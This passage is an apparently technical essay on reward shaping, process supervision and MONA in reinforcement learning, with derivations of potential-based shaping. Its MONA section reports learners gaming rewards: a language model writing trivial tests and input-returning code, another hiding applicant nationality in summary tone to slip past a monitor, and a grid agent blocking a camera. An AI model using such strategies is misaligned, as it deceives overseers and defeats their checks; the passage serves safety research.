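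The theory makes strong assumptions. The states fit in a table, each state can occur at only one time step, and the algorithm is given the reward function, so it has to learn only the transitions. The algorithm also needs a value for $\beta$, although Gupta and colleagues show that it can choose one from a list of candidates as it learns. Most importantly, $\beta\widetilde V$ must be a true ceiling on the value of a state. If it is below the real value of a state on the best route, clipping can hide that route permanently.

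Despite the paper's title, its algorithm does not do reward shaping as most researchers define it. The algorithm uses the estimate but never adds it to the reward, so the learner cannot earn reward from it. The theorem's guarantee does not apply if an engineer instead rewards the learner with $\widetilde V(s)$ for each step spent in state $s$, and in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example that reward would produce the worst possible policy. UCBVI-Shaped is closer to Van Roy's chess program, which starts with some knowledge of the value of queens. The theorem shows that a designer's knowledge can save a great deal of exploration, which is fully compatible with rewarding only the end result.

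### Judging the process

The safety argument took its modern form in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. It distinguishes between supervising outcomes, where a system is trained on how well its results score, and supervising process, where people judge whether each part of the work is the right thing to do. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and its components, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

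They give two reasons to train on process rather than outcomes. First, some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years, produce no outcome in time to train on. Second, any measure of outcomes is a proxy, and a capable enough optimiser will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to raise the measure. A business adviser trained on returns learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight, while one trained on process copies decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has examined them carefully.

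Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction", but it depends on splitting long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. They also concede that developers can "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single metric, and that end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. They argue for process based on which measures to trust, and don't claim that it speeds up learning.

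In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school maths problems and measured how often its final answers were wrong and how often solutions with correct final answers contained a faulty step, which they called trace error.

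The table gives some of Uesato and colleagues' results. In "outcome training", the model generated many solutions and learned from those with the right answer. In "imitation", it learned from solutions written by people, which counts as process feedback because people supplied every step. A reward model is a separate model that scores solutions. The researchers trained one kind to predict whether the final answer would be right, and another on people's judgements of each step.

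| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome training | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
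| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome training got nearly as many answers right, but many more of those answers came from bad reasoning. We would expect this from the safety argument, since a reward for the answer doesn't depend on the steps. The trace figures are noisy, though, and the 12.4 per cent could be anything from 2.1 to 22.8 per cent, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

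The last two rows don't fit neatly into a simple division between outcome and process. After imitation, the choice of reward model made almost no difference to the learner. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

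In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI returned to the question with a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. They collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. These labels locate the first mistake in a wrong solution, while an outcome label shows only that there is one somewhere. When the process reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, it picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of the problems. On recent science and maths exams it picked correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

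Because the two large reward models had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with the large process model supplying the labels. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data. But in these experiments the reward models only chose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the reward models' scores, so the results don't show that such training would have made it learn faster or behave better. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the findings would extend beyond maths.

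### MONA: approval in place of later reward

Judging each step does not remove the incentive to cheat if the learner still maximises its total reward over the whole attempt. It can take an early step that looks acceptable but makes a later reward easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning a bad strategy that scores well only through a combination of steps. They propose changing both what the learner optimises and the rewards it receives.

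An ordinary learner in state $s$ picks the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the reward it expects later. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it picks

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule. Because the approval already covers the action's expected later effects, the learner doesn't have to predict them. Nothing that happens after the step affects the learner's score for it.

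The corridor with a bonus of 0.2 per cell shows why this helps. An ordinary learner earns the most reward there by circling forever. A one-step learner in the last cell compares 1.2 for the correct button with 0 for the wrong one, so it presses the correct button and leaves.

In the three-state example, the value function works well as approval, even though it is a disastrous reward for an ordinary learner. A one-step learner in the middle state would get 18.3 for staying and 19.6 for moving to the goal, so it moves. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. They also show that MONA does at least as well as a given expert if the approval is based on the expert's policy instead.

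A MONA learner has a reward horizon of 1 by design, because all the reward that counts for an action arrives with that action. This suggests it should learn quickly when the approval is good, but Farquhar and colleagues were testing safety and did not measure how many attempts it saves.

MONA requires the overseer to base its approval on an action's expected merits and to ignore the action's actual results. This directly conflicts with the advice to reward only results.

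### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to cheat. In each one, they compared an ordinary learner with one that received the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead its training optimised.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at such problems to show any improvement. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA learner scored lower on the training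 reward but clearly higher on thorough tests that neither learner had seen.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA scored about that. The ordinary learner scored more, but its results dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationality in otherwise identical applications. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor almost never detected. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants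 than for Welsh ones.

The third, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for double the reward. A one-step learner with accurate approval pushed in one box as intended, while learners with longer horizons blocked the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, so it does more than steer exploration away from that strategy.

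These tests also show how much the method depends on good approval. Without approval, the learner in the grid needed a longer horizon to finish the task. With noisy approval, it also needed a longer horizon to perform well, though it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. All three environments are small, and the two with language models have only two steps. The researchers also tried a fourth environment, a series of auctions in which they expected ordinary learners to collude. Stable collusion never appeared, so the auctions could not show whether MONA prevents it.

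### The judge as a proxy

Supporters of outcome rewards make the strong objection that a judge of steps is itself a proxy. It can be wrong, a learner can exploit its errors, and it limits the learner to moves whose merits the judge can detect.

Farquhar and colleagues accept the second limitation and illustrate it with "Move 37" from the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved the move, so a MONA learner would have had little chance of learning it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and leave no errors to exploit. When the outcome measure is unreliable, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the measure's errors, and the overseer often can't tell which. In 2025 they judged that the risks from the systems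 of the time were too small to justify the loss in performance, and advised developers not to use MONA on them.

They also accept that the judge can be fooled within a single step. A MONA learner still has an incentive to make its action look good to the overseer, and in the programming task it could hard-code the expected outputs. The method reduces multi-step cheating to single-step cheating, which they expect to be easier to catch, provided the steps are small enough to evaluate.

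Approval that follows outcomes more closely gives the learner more useful information, but it also restores the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the actual decision of a fixed copy of the model that read the summary. The learner began cheating again, because a gloomy or cheerful tone influenced the copy too.

In practice the approval will usually come from a model trained on limited data. Heath (2026) tested that case in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original results, the ordinary learner blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of attempts, while MONA with perfect approval never did and completed the task properly in 99.9 per cent. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and one cheating, and rewarded the difference. The best run showed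 no cheating but completed the task properly in only 11.9 per cent of attempts.

That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. An agent that seldom finishes anything has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from the result whether the judge is safe or just too weak to teach the task.

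## The case for shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Some researchers think designers can avoid the trade-off between speed and safety. They accept that progress rewards can distort a task, but recommend a form that provably doesn't.

The idea came from a well-known failure. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

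Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four places leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent gains 1 per round trip between two places. With no discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever eventually collects more than any reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step in the wrong direction fixes this. A round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

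Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping to solve the bicycle task, with one network for balance and another for steering. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) cites work from about 20 years later in which a single agent learned both without shaping, using newer algorithms.

### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from $s$ to $s'$:

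$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential is like height on a hillside, where the agent earns reward for climbing and loses it on the way down. According to the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward, for every choice of $\Phi$, even a poor one.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

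The potential of each state between the first and last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

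The same argument applies from any state onwards, which gives

$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. As Klassen notes, this is true of every policy, so a policy that falls short of the best by 0.1 still falls short by 0.1 after shaping.

Without discounting, a loop earns no shaping reward in total, because the agent ends at the same potential it started from. With discounting, Bahrpeyma points out that individual moves around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a state has a potential of −1. An agent that stays there receives $0.9 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.1$ at every step for doing nothing, and the discounted sum of these rewards over an infinite run is 1. An agent that starts in this state and goes anywhere else also collects a discounted total of 1 in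 shaping reward, so staying gives it no advantage.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any addition not of this form will change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works therefore has no other safe choice.

A designer who knows the environment can also use bonuses that are not potential-based. The earlier corridor bonus of 0.1 for each move forward is one example, because falling back to the start carries no penalty. It left the best policy unchanged, but only because of the numbers in that corridor, and doubling the bonus changed the best policy.

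*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) writes the task as a linear program to show why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The program's variables are the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state, and the policy's return is a weighted sum of them. When the added reward is potential-based, these variables cancel out of its contribution to the return, leaving a constant that depends only on where the agent starts. With any other form, the designer has to fit the added reward to the transition probabilities to get the same result. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

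### The corridor with a potential

To apply this to the corridor, we number the cells from 0 at the start to $N-1$ at the far end, and count the outside as $N$. We use no discount and set $\Phi(s) = -(N-s)/N$, which is minus the fraction of the corridor remaining. A correct press then earns $1/N$ in shaping reward. A wrong press in cell $i$ sends the learner back to the start and earns $-i/N$.

Suppose a learner tries both buttons once in each cell and from then on presses the one that paid more. It needs $N$ correct presses to get out. A wrong press in cell $i$ wastes that press and the $i$ presses needed to get back, and the learner makes this mistake at most once per cell. The total is therefore at most

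$$N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(i+1) = \frac{N(N-1)}{2} + 2N.$$

For ten cells this is 65 presses, while random pressing takes 2,046 on average.

The potential shortens the reward horizon to 1, as the bonus for each move forward did, but the learner now gains nothing by looping. If it gets out, it receives exactly 1 in total shaping reward for that attempt, whether it walks straight out or falls back twenty times. If it stays inside, its running total never exceeds 0.9.

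The designer needs to know how far along the corridor each cell is, but not which button is correct. In general, the ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$. With this choice, the expected shaped reward for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is the optimal advantage, 0 for the best action and negative for every other. A designer who knew $V^*$ exactly would have little left to teach, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of it.

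Ng and colleagues constructed such estimates from distances and subgoals. In one of their test grids, every step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time, with a random move otherwise. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used minus that number as the potential. In another grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they estimated the steps left by multiplying the estimated length of the whole journey by the fraction of subgoals still to reach. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, compute the potential automatically. The designer describes a simplified version of the task, such as a building in which each room is a single state, and the solution to that version supplies the potential for the real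 task.

### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for a Q-learner with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values. A learner that starts with the table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards as well as the task reward is equivalent to one that receives only the task reward but starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$.

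Give both learners the same experience: action $a$ in state $s$, reward $r$, next state $s'$. Q-learning moves the entry for $(s,a)$ by a fraction of an error. For the shaped learner this error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

If the second learner's table is higher by exactly $\Phi$ in every state, its error is

$$\delta' = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big).$$

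$\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. Both entries then change by the same amount, so if the tables differ by $\Phi$ before an update, they still do afterwards. The tables differed by $\Phi$ at the start, so they differ by $\Phi$ after every update.

For example, suppose both learners make their first correct press in cell 5 of the ten-cell corridor, and each update covers half the error. The shaped learner has zeros in its table and receives a shaping reward of 0.1, so its error is 0.1 and its entry for cell 5 rises from 0 to 0.05. The other learner receives no reward, but its table contains −0.5 for cell 5 and −0.4 for cell 6, so its error is also 0.1 and its entry for cell 5 rises from −0.5 to −0.45.

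The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, since adding the same number to every Q-value in a state doesn't affect the comparison. The most common rules work this way, including $\epsilon$-greedy selection, which usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. Wiewiora concludes that designers with a table of states should put the potential into the starting values instead of the reward.

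This brings the view close to Sutton and Barto's advice that a designer's knowledge doesn't belong in the reward. Giving a chess program starting estimates that favour queens, as Van Roy suggests, is equivalent to potential-based shaping. In the tabular case, then, people who want to reward only the end result can still get everything a potential offers by setting the starting estimates.

A similar result holds for policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly by making actions with high returns more likely. These methods often subtract from the return a baseline, a number that depends only on the state. This makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. Canonaco and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potential $\Phi$ as the baseline. Many of these methods already learn a baseline from their own data, so a potential mainly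 helps early in training, when that baseline is still poor, or when the designer knows something that isn't in the data.

Wiewiora's result also means that a potential can slow learning severely if it makes the starting values too pessimistic, even though the best policy is unchanged. Koenig and Simmons had shown that starting values strongly affect how quickly a learner first finds a goal. If the values are too low, the time can be exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values keep it polynomial.

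### Attempts that end

The telescoping proof requires the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ to vanish. The term may not vanish when an attempt ends after a finite number of steps, and the agent's choices can affect which state comes last. Grześ gives an example in which the starting state has potential 0. One action ends the attempt with a reward of 0 in a state with potential 1,000, and another ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the ending with an original reward of 0 whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

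Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends solves the problem. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up, and the shaping rewards again add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy. The corridor potential already satisfies this rule, because the outside has potential 0.

The rule also has to cover attempts that a time limit cuts short. The state where such an attempt stops has zero potential for that attempt, but keeps its usual potential in others. Canonaco and colleagues show that designers can sometimes skip this correction. In goal-reaching tasks, shaping without it still preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit.

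The correction preserves the optimal policy but can give the learner misleading rewards. Suppose a time limit stops an attempt in the corridor just after a wrong press in the first cell. The final state now has zero potential, so the press receives a shaping reward of $0 - (-1) = 1$, ten times that for a correct press. Because the learner doesn't observe the time, it can't attribute this reward to the time limit rather than the button.

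### Potentials that change or depend on actions

Designers often want to update the potential during training, for instance when it comes from improving value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged if each state's potential is taken at the time the agent is in that state. The shaping reward is then $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$, where $k$ counts the steps, and the terms still cancel. However, shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing different starting values.

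Bahrpeyma describes how this can fail in modern systems, which store past moves and learn from them again. If the program recalculates the arrival state's potential with the latest version of the potential function but keeps the old value for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both, each update uses a valid potential-based reward, but the learner is training on a reward that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma also warns that when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the theorem applies only to a larger process that includes those estimates, so the guarantee is weaker than one about the original task.

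A potential that depends on the action, $\Phi(s,a)$, is a more serious problem. The shaping rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. Each Q-value falls by $\Phi(s,a)$, a different amount for each action, so the ranking of actions can change. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan showed in 2003 that the learner has to correct for this when it selects an action. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover action terms such as an energy penalty or a reviewer's approval. If they are part of what the designer wants, they belong in the task reward, because state-based shaping preserves the best behaviour under that reward.

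In 2025, Forbes and colleagues proposed a different remedy, ADOPS, which Bahrpeyma reviews. It uses the learner's value estimates to adjust a bonus at each step, so that actions that are worse for the task remain worse after the bonus is added. It allows bonuses that depend on actions, such as rewards for novelty. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPS kept the benefit of a novelty bonus, while earlier corrections modelled on potential-based shaping did no better than unshaped exploration. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

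### Starting values and a constant shift

In theory, adding the same constant to every potential does not change the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that in practice it can determine whether the agent learns at all.

When a Q-learner makes its first update in a new part of the environment, every entry there still has its starting value $Q_{\text{init}}$. The update raises the chosen action's entry if the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$ and lowers it if the reward is smaller. A useful potential should therefore make the shaped reward exceed this threshold for good moves and fall below it for bad ones. If the reward is above the threshold for every move, the learner repeats whatever it happened to try first, and if it is below for every move, the learner has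 to work through all the alternatives, often several times.

Even a perfect potential can fail this test. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. With starting values of −1 or 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it learned quickly, but its performance took much longer to stabilise. Their analysis suggests that the best starting value is slightly below zero, because the agent then values the first correct action it tries above the others immediately.

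Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma-1}.$$

The shift adds a constant $b$ to the shaped reward for every move except one that ends the attempt. Setting $b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r$, where $r$ is the usual task reward per step, puts the threshold in the right place. In a grid with a reward only at the goal, this was the only shift tested that led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

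The results were more mixed when each step in the grid gave a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and starting values of 0, the recommended shift lowers every potential by 20. Moving into a final state with zero potential then earns a large positive reward, even if the attempt ends only because time has run out. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to an ordinary square where an earlier attempt had timed out.

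They also tested the shift with neural networks. In *Mountain Car*, where each step gives a reward of −1, they used the car's speed as the potential. Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and a shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In *Cart Pole*, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, shifts of zero or below beat unshaped training, while positive shifts ruined training.

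Discounting causes a further problem when potentials vary continuously. If $\Phi(s)$ is positive, a move that raises the potential by less than $\Phi(s)(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ receives a negative shaping reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.8, the agent is penalised for any improvement smaller than about 0.008. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially, which make small improvements count for more.

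### At most a factor of two

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, studied how much a potential can help, and their answer seems discouraging. They consider tasks that never end, where the aim is the highest average reward per step and each reward is between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Their measure of difficulty starts with the cost of getting from one state to another, counted as the reward the agent misses on the way by earning less than $r_{\max}$. The maximum expected hitting cost is this cost for the worst pair of states, using the cheapest policy for each pair:

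$$\kappa = \max_{s,s'}\,\min_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}(r_{\max}-r_t)\right],$$

where $h$ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach $s'$ from $s$.

This number matters for algorithms like UCRL2, which keeps a range of plausible models of the environment and acts on the most favourable one. Dai and Walter show that its regret is at most proportional to $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is above 1. The upper bound on the number of steps it needs to reach a given level of performance grows roughly with $\kappa^2$.

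Shaping can raise or lower $\kappa$ by at most a factor of two, provided that $\kappa$ is finite and the best average reward is below $r_{\max}$. The proof again uses loops. A potential changes the cost of travelling from $s$ to $s'$ by $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s')$ and the cost of returning by the opposite amount, so the cost of the round trip stays the same. In the original task, the round trip between the worst pair of states costs at least $\kappa$, so under any potential at least one direction still costs $\kappa/2$ or more. Shaping can't more than double $\kappa$ either, because subtracting the same potential would then more than halve it. A potential therefore improves the bound on the number of steps by at most about a factor of four.

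In their example, the reward is 0.89 per step in one state and 0.90 in the other. One action stays put, and the other has a 1 in 20 chance of switching states. Within each state, both actions have the same immediate reward, so it can't be used to tell which is better. With a potential of 0.1 added to the better state, trying to switch out of the worse state has an average immediate reward of 0.895, compared with 0.89 for staying. In the better state, staying has the higher reward. The right action now has the higher immediate reward in both states, yet $\kappa$ falls only from 2.2 to 2.1.

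In the corridor, a potential reduced 2,046 presses to 65, but that comparison was with random pressing. A learner could instead map the corridor as it goes, assume that each button always does the same thing, and head for the nearest button it hasn't tried. It would never need to repeat a mistake, so it would get out within the same 65 presses without any shaping. The potential makes up for poor exploration, so a learner that already explores well has much less to gain from it.

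The R-max algorithm treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it had the best possible outcome. Grześ found that potentials on the states R-max already knows don't affect how it explores. Potentials help only if the designer also assigns them to unknown states, where they can influence which ones R-max visits first. If those potentials are zero or higher, R-max keeps its guarantee of efficient learning.

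The limit on rewards is another reason the two results don't conflict. Dai and Walter require the shaped rewards to stay between 0 and $r_{\max}$, but in the ten-cell corridor a wrong press in the last cell earns −0.9 and the correct one earns 1.1. They acknowledge that a designer who doesn't know the environment may easily choose a potential that breaks the limit. They also expect shaping could help more in discounted tasks or with simpler learners, such as Sarsa (a close relative of Q-learning) with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration.

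Large practical gains are therefore plausible, since many deep learning systems explore in simple ways. Canonaco and colleagues report that on three Atari games, shaping allowed a plain network to match the performance of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. But a measured speed-up depends on how well the unshaped learner explored, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain better exploration alone would have achieved.

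### What invariance leaves open

The theorem compares policies. It doesn't determine which policy training will produce in a limited time or, as Bahrpeyma notes, whether a potential will speed up learning or slow it down. Suppose the designer of the corridor gets the sign wrong and uses $\Phi(s) = (N-s)/N$. Getting out is still the best policy, but a correct press in the first cell now earns a reward of $-0.1$, while a wrong one earns 0. The learner that repeats the button with the higher reward will therefore almost always end up at the start, pressing the wrong button forever.

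The same problem can occur with a sensible potential. In *Mountain Car* the potential rewards speed, but the car has to slow down each time it changes direction to build up momentum. With enough training, a network should learn to slow down despite the short-term loss, but if training stops early, it may have learned mainly to go fast. The designer can still detect this from the score, because potential-based shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so no policy can gain on the shaped reward while losing on the task reward.

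That protection extends only to the task reward as the designer wrote it. Dai and Walter recommend that designers first write a reward that faithfully expresses the task and then add their other knowledge through a potential. If the reward is wrong, the potential preserves the mistake. In the Camera Dropbox test, for example, blocking the camera earned double the reward, so it would remain the best policy under any potential, and a good potential would only help the agent learn it sooner. MONA prevented this behaviour by changing which policy was best, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

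## How many more trials a sparse reward needs in theory

The time shaping can save depends on how long the learner would take without it. Without shaping, the time a learner needs when exploring at random can grow exponentially with the length of the task, although many practical tasks are far easier.

### Random pressing in the corridor

Let $E_n$ be the average number of presses that random pressing needs to get past the first $n$ cells. The learner first has to get past $n-1$ cells, which takes $E_{n-1}$ presses, and then press once more. Half the time this last press is wrong and the learner has to start again, which takes another $E_n$ presses on average. Therefore

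$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac12 E_n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2.$$

Since $E_0 = 0$, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general $E_N = 2^{N+1} - 2$. A corridor of 10 cells takes 2,046 presses on average, one of 20 cells takes about 2.1 million, and one of 40 cells takes about 2.2 trillion.

These figures cover only the wait for the first reward. The learner then has to work out which presses earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Q-learning starting from a table of zeros fills in one cell per exit, from the far end back to the start. If the learner always presses the button with the higher entry and chooses at random when the two are equal, it needs an average of 1,022 presses after the first exit to get an entry for the ninth cell, another 510 for the eighth, and so on. It needs about 2,060 more presses in total to get the right entry in every cell, so credit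 assignment takes about as long as finding the reward.

Credit assignment is easier to speed up than finding the first exit. If the learner stored its last ten presses and updated the table for them in reverse order, it would learn the whole route from a single exit, but methods like this don't help before the first exit.

### The worst case

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) bounds the number of steps a learner needs for an even chance of finding the best policy in a deterministic environment. With $A$ actions and attempts of $T$ steps, one algorithm needs at most $T\lceil A^T/2\rceil$ steps in any such environment, but for any algorithm there is some environment where it needs at least $T(\lceil A^T/2\rceil - 1)$.

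In the hard environment, exactly one sequence of $T$ actions earns a reward. There are $A^T$ sequences, so the learner has to try about half of them for an even chance of finding the right one. With two actions and ten steps per attempt, that is 512 attempts, or 5,120 steps in total.

The corridor is easier for a learner that maps it, because each wrong press rules out a button. Such a learner gets out of 20 cells within 230 presses. In the worst case, every sequence of actions leads through its own states, so a failed attempt rules out only that sequence. Random exploration is exponentially slow in both environments, and in the worst case so is every other kind of exploration. Koenig and Simmons proved that even simple learners can avoid exponential time in small environments if the designer penalizes each action.

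### Why practice is often easier

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, with three actions, the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ training steps. Two standard algorithms, PPO (a policy gradient method) and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table), solve them in fewer than 1.5 million. Both explore more or less at random.

To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a simpler algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which chooses the actions of an attempt one at a time. At each step it tries every sequence of $k$ actions from that point, plays each sequence $m$ times, and acts at random for the rest of the attempt. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward. Laud and DeJong's algorithm also tries every short sequence, but GORP counts rewards that come after the sequence as well, because it continues the attempt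 with random actions.

Choosing one action this way takes $A^k m$ attempts of $T$ steps, and there are $T$ actions to choose, so the total is

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}.$$

The effective horizon $H$ is the smallest exponent that works:

$$H = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP an even chance of finding the best policy. GORP then needs $T^2A^H$ steps. For the *Freeway* task, $H$ is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. That is still more than a hundred times too high, but it is much closer than $10^{25}$.

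The number of repetitions depends on how easily the learner can distinguish the best action from the others by playing randomly afterwards. Suppose an attempt in the ten-cell corridor allows exactly ten presses. Random pressing then reaches the exit once in 512 attempts on average after a correct first press, and never after a wrong one. GORP therefore needs hundreds of attempts to tell the two buttons apart. In general, when only one sequence earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the attempt.

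If the single reward at the end is instead the number of correct presses out of ten, the average score is 5.5 after a correct first press and 4.5 after a wrong one. About 20 attempts with each button are usually enough to show the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point with an example in which every optimal action earns a point, and the effective horizon is short whether the learner receives the points immediately or all at the end. A late reward does little harm to this kind of learner if slightly better attempts score slightly higher.

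### The evidence from 155 environments

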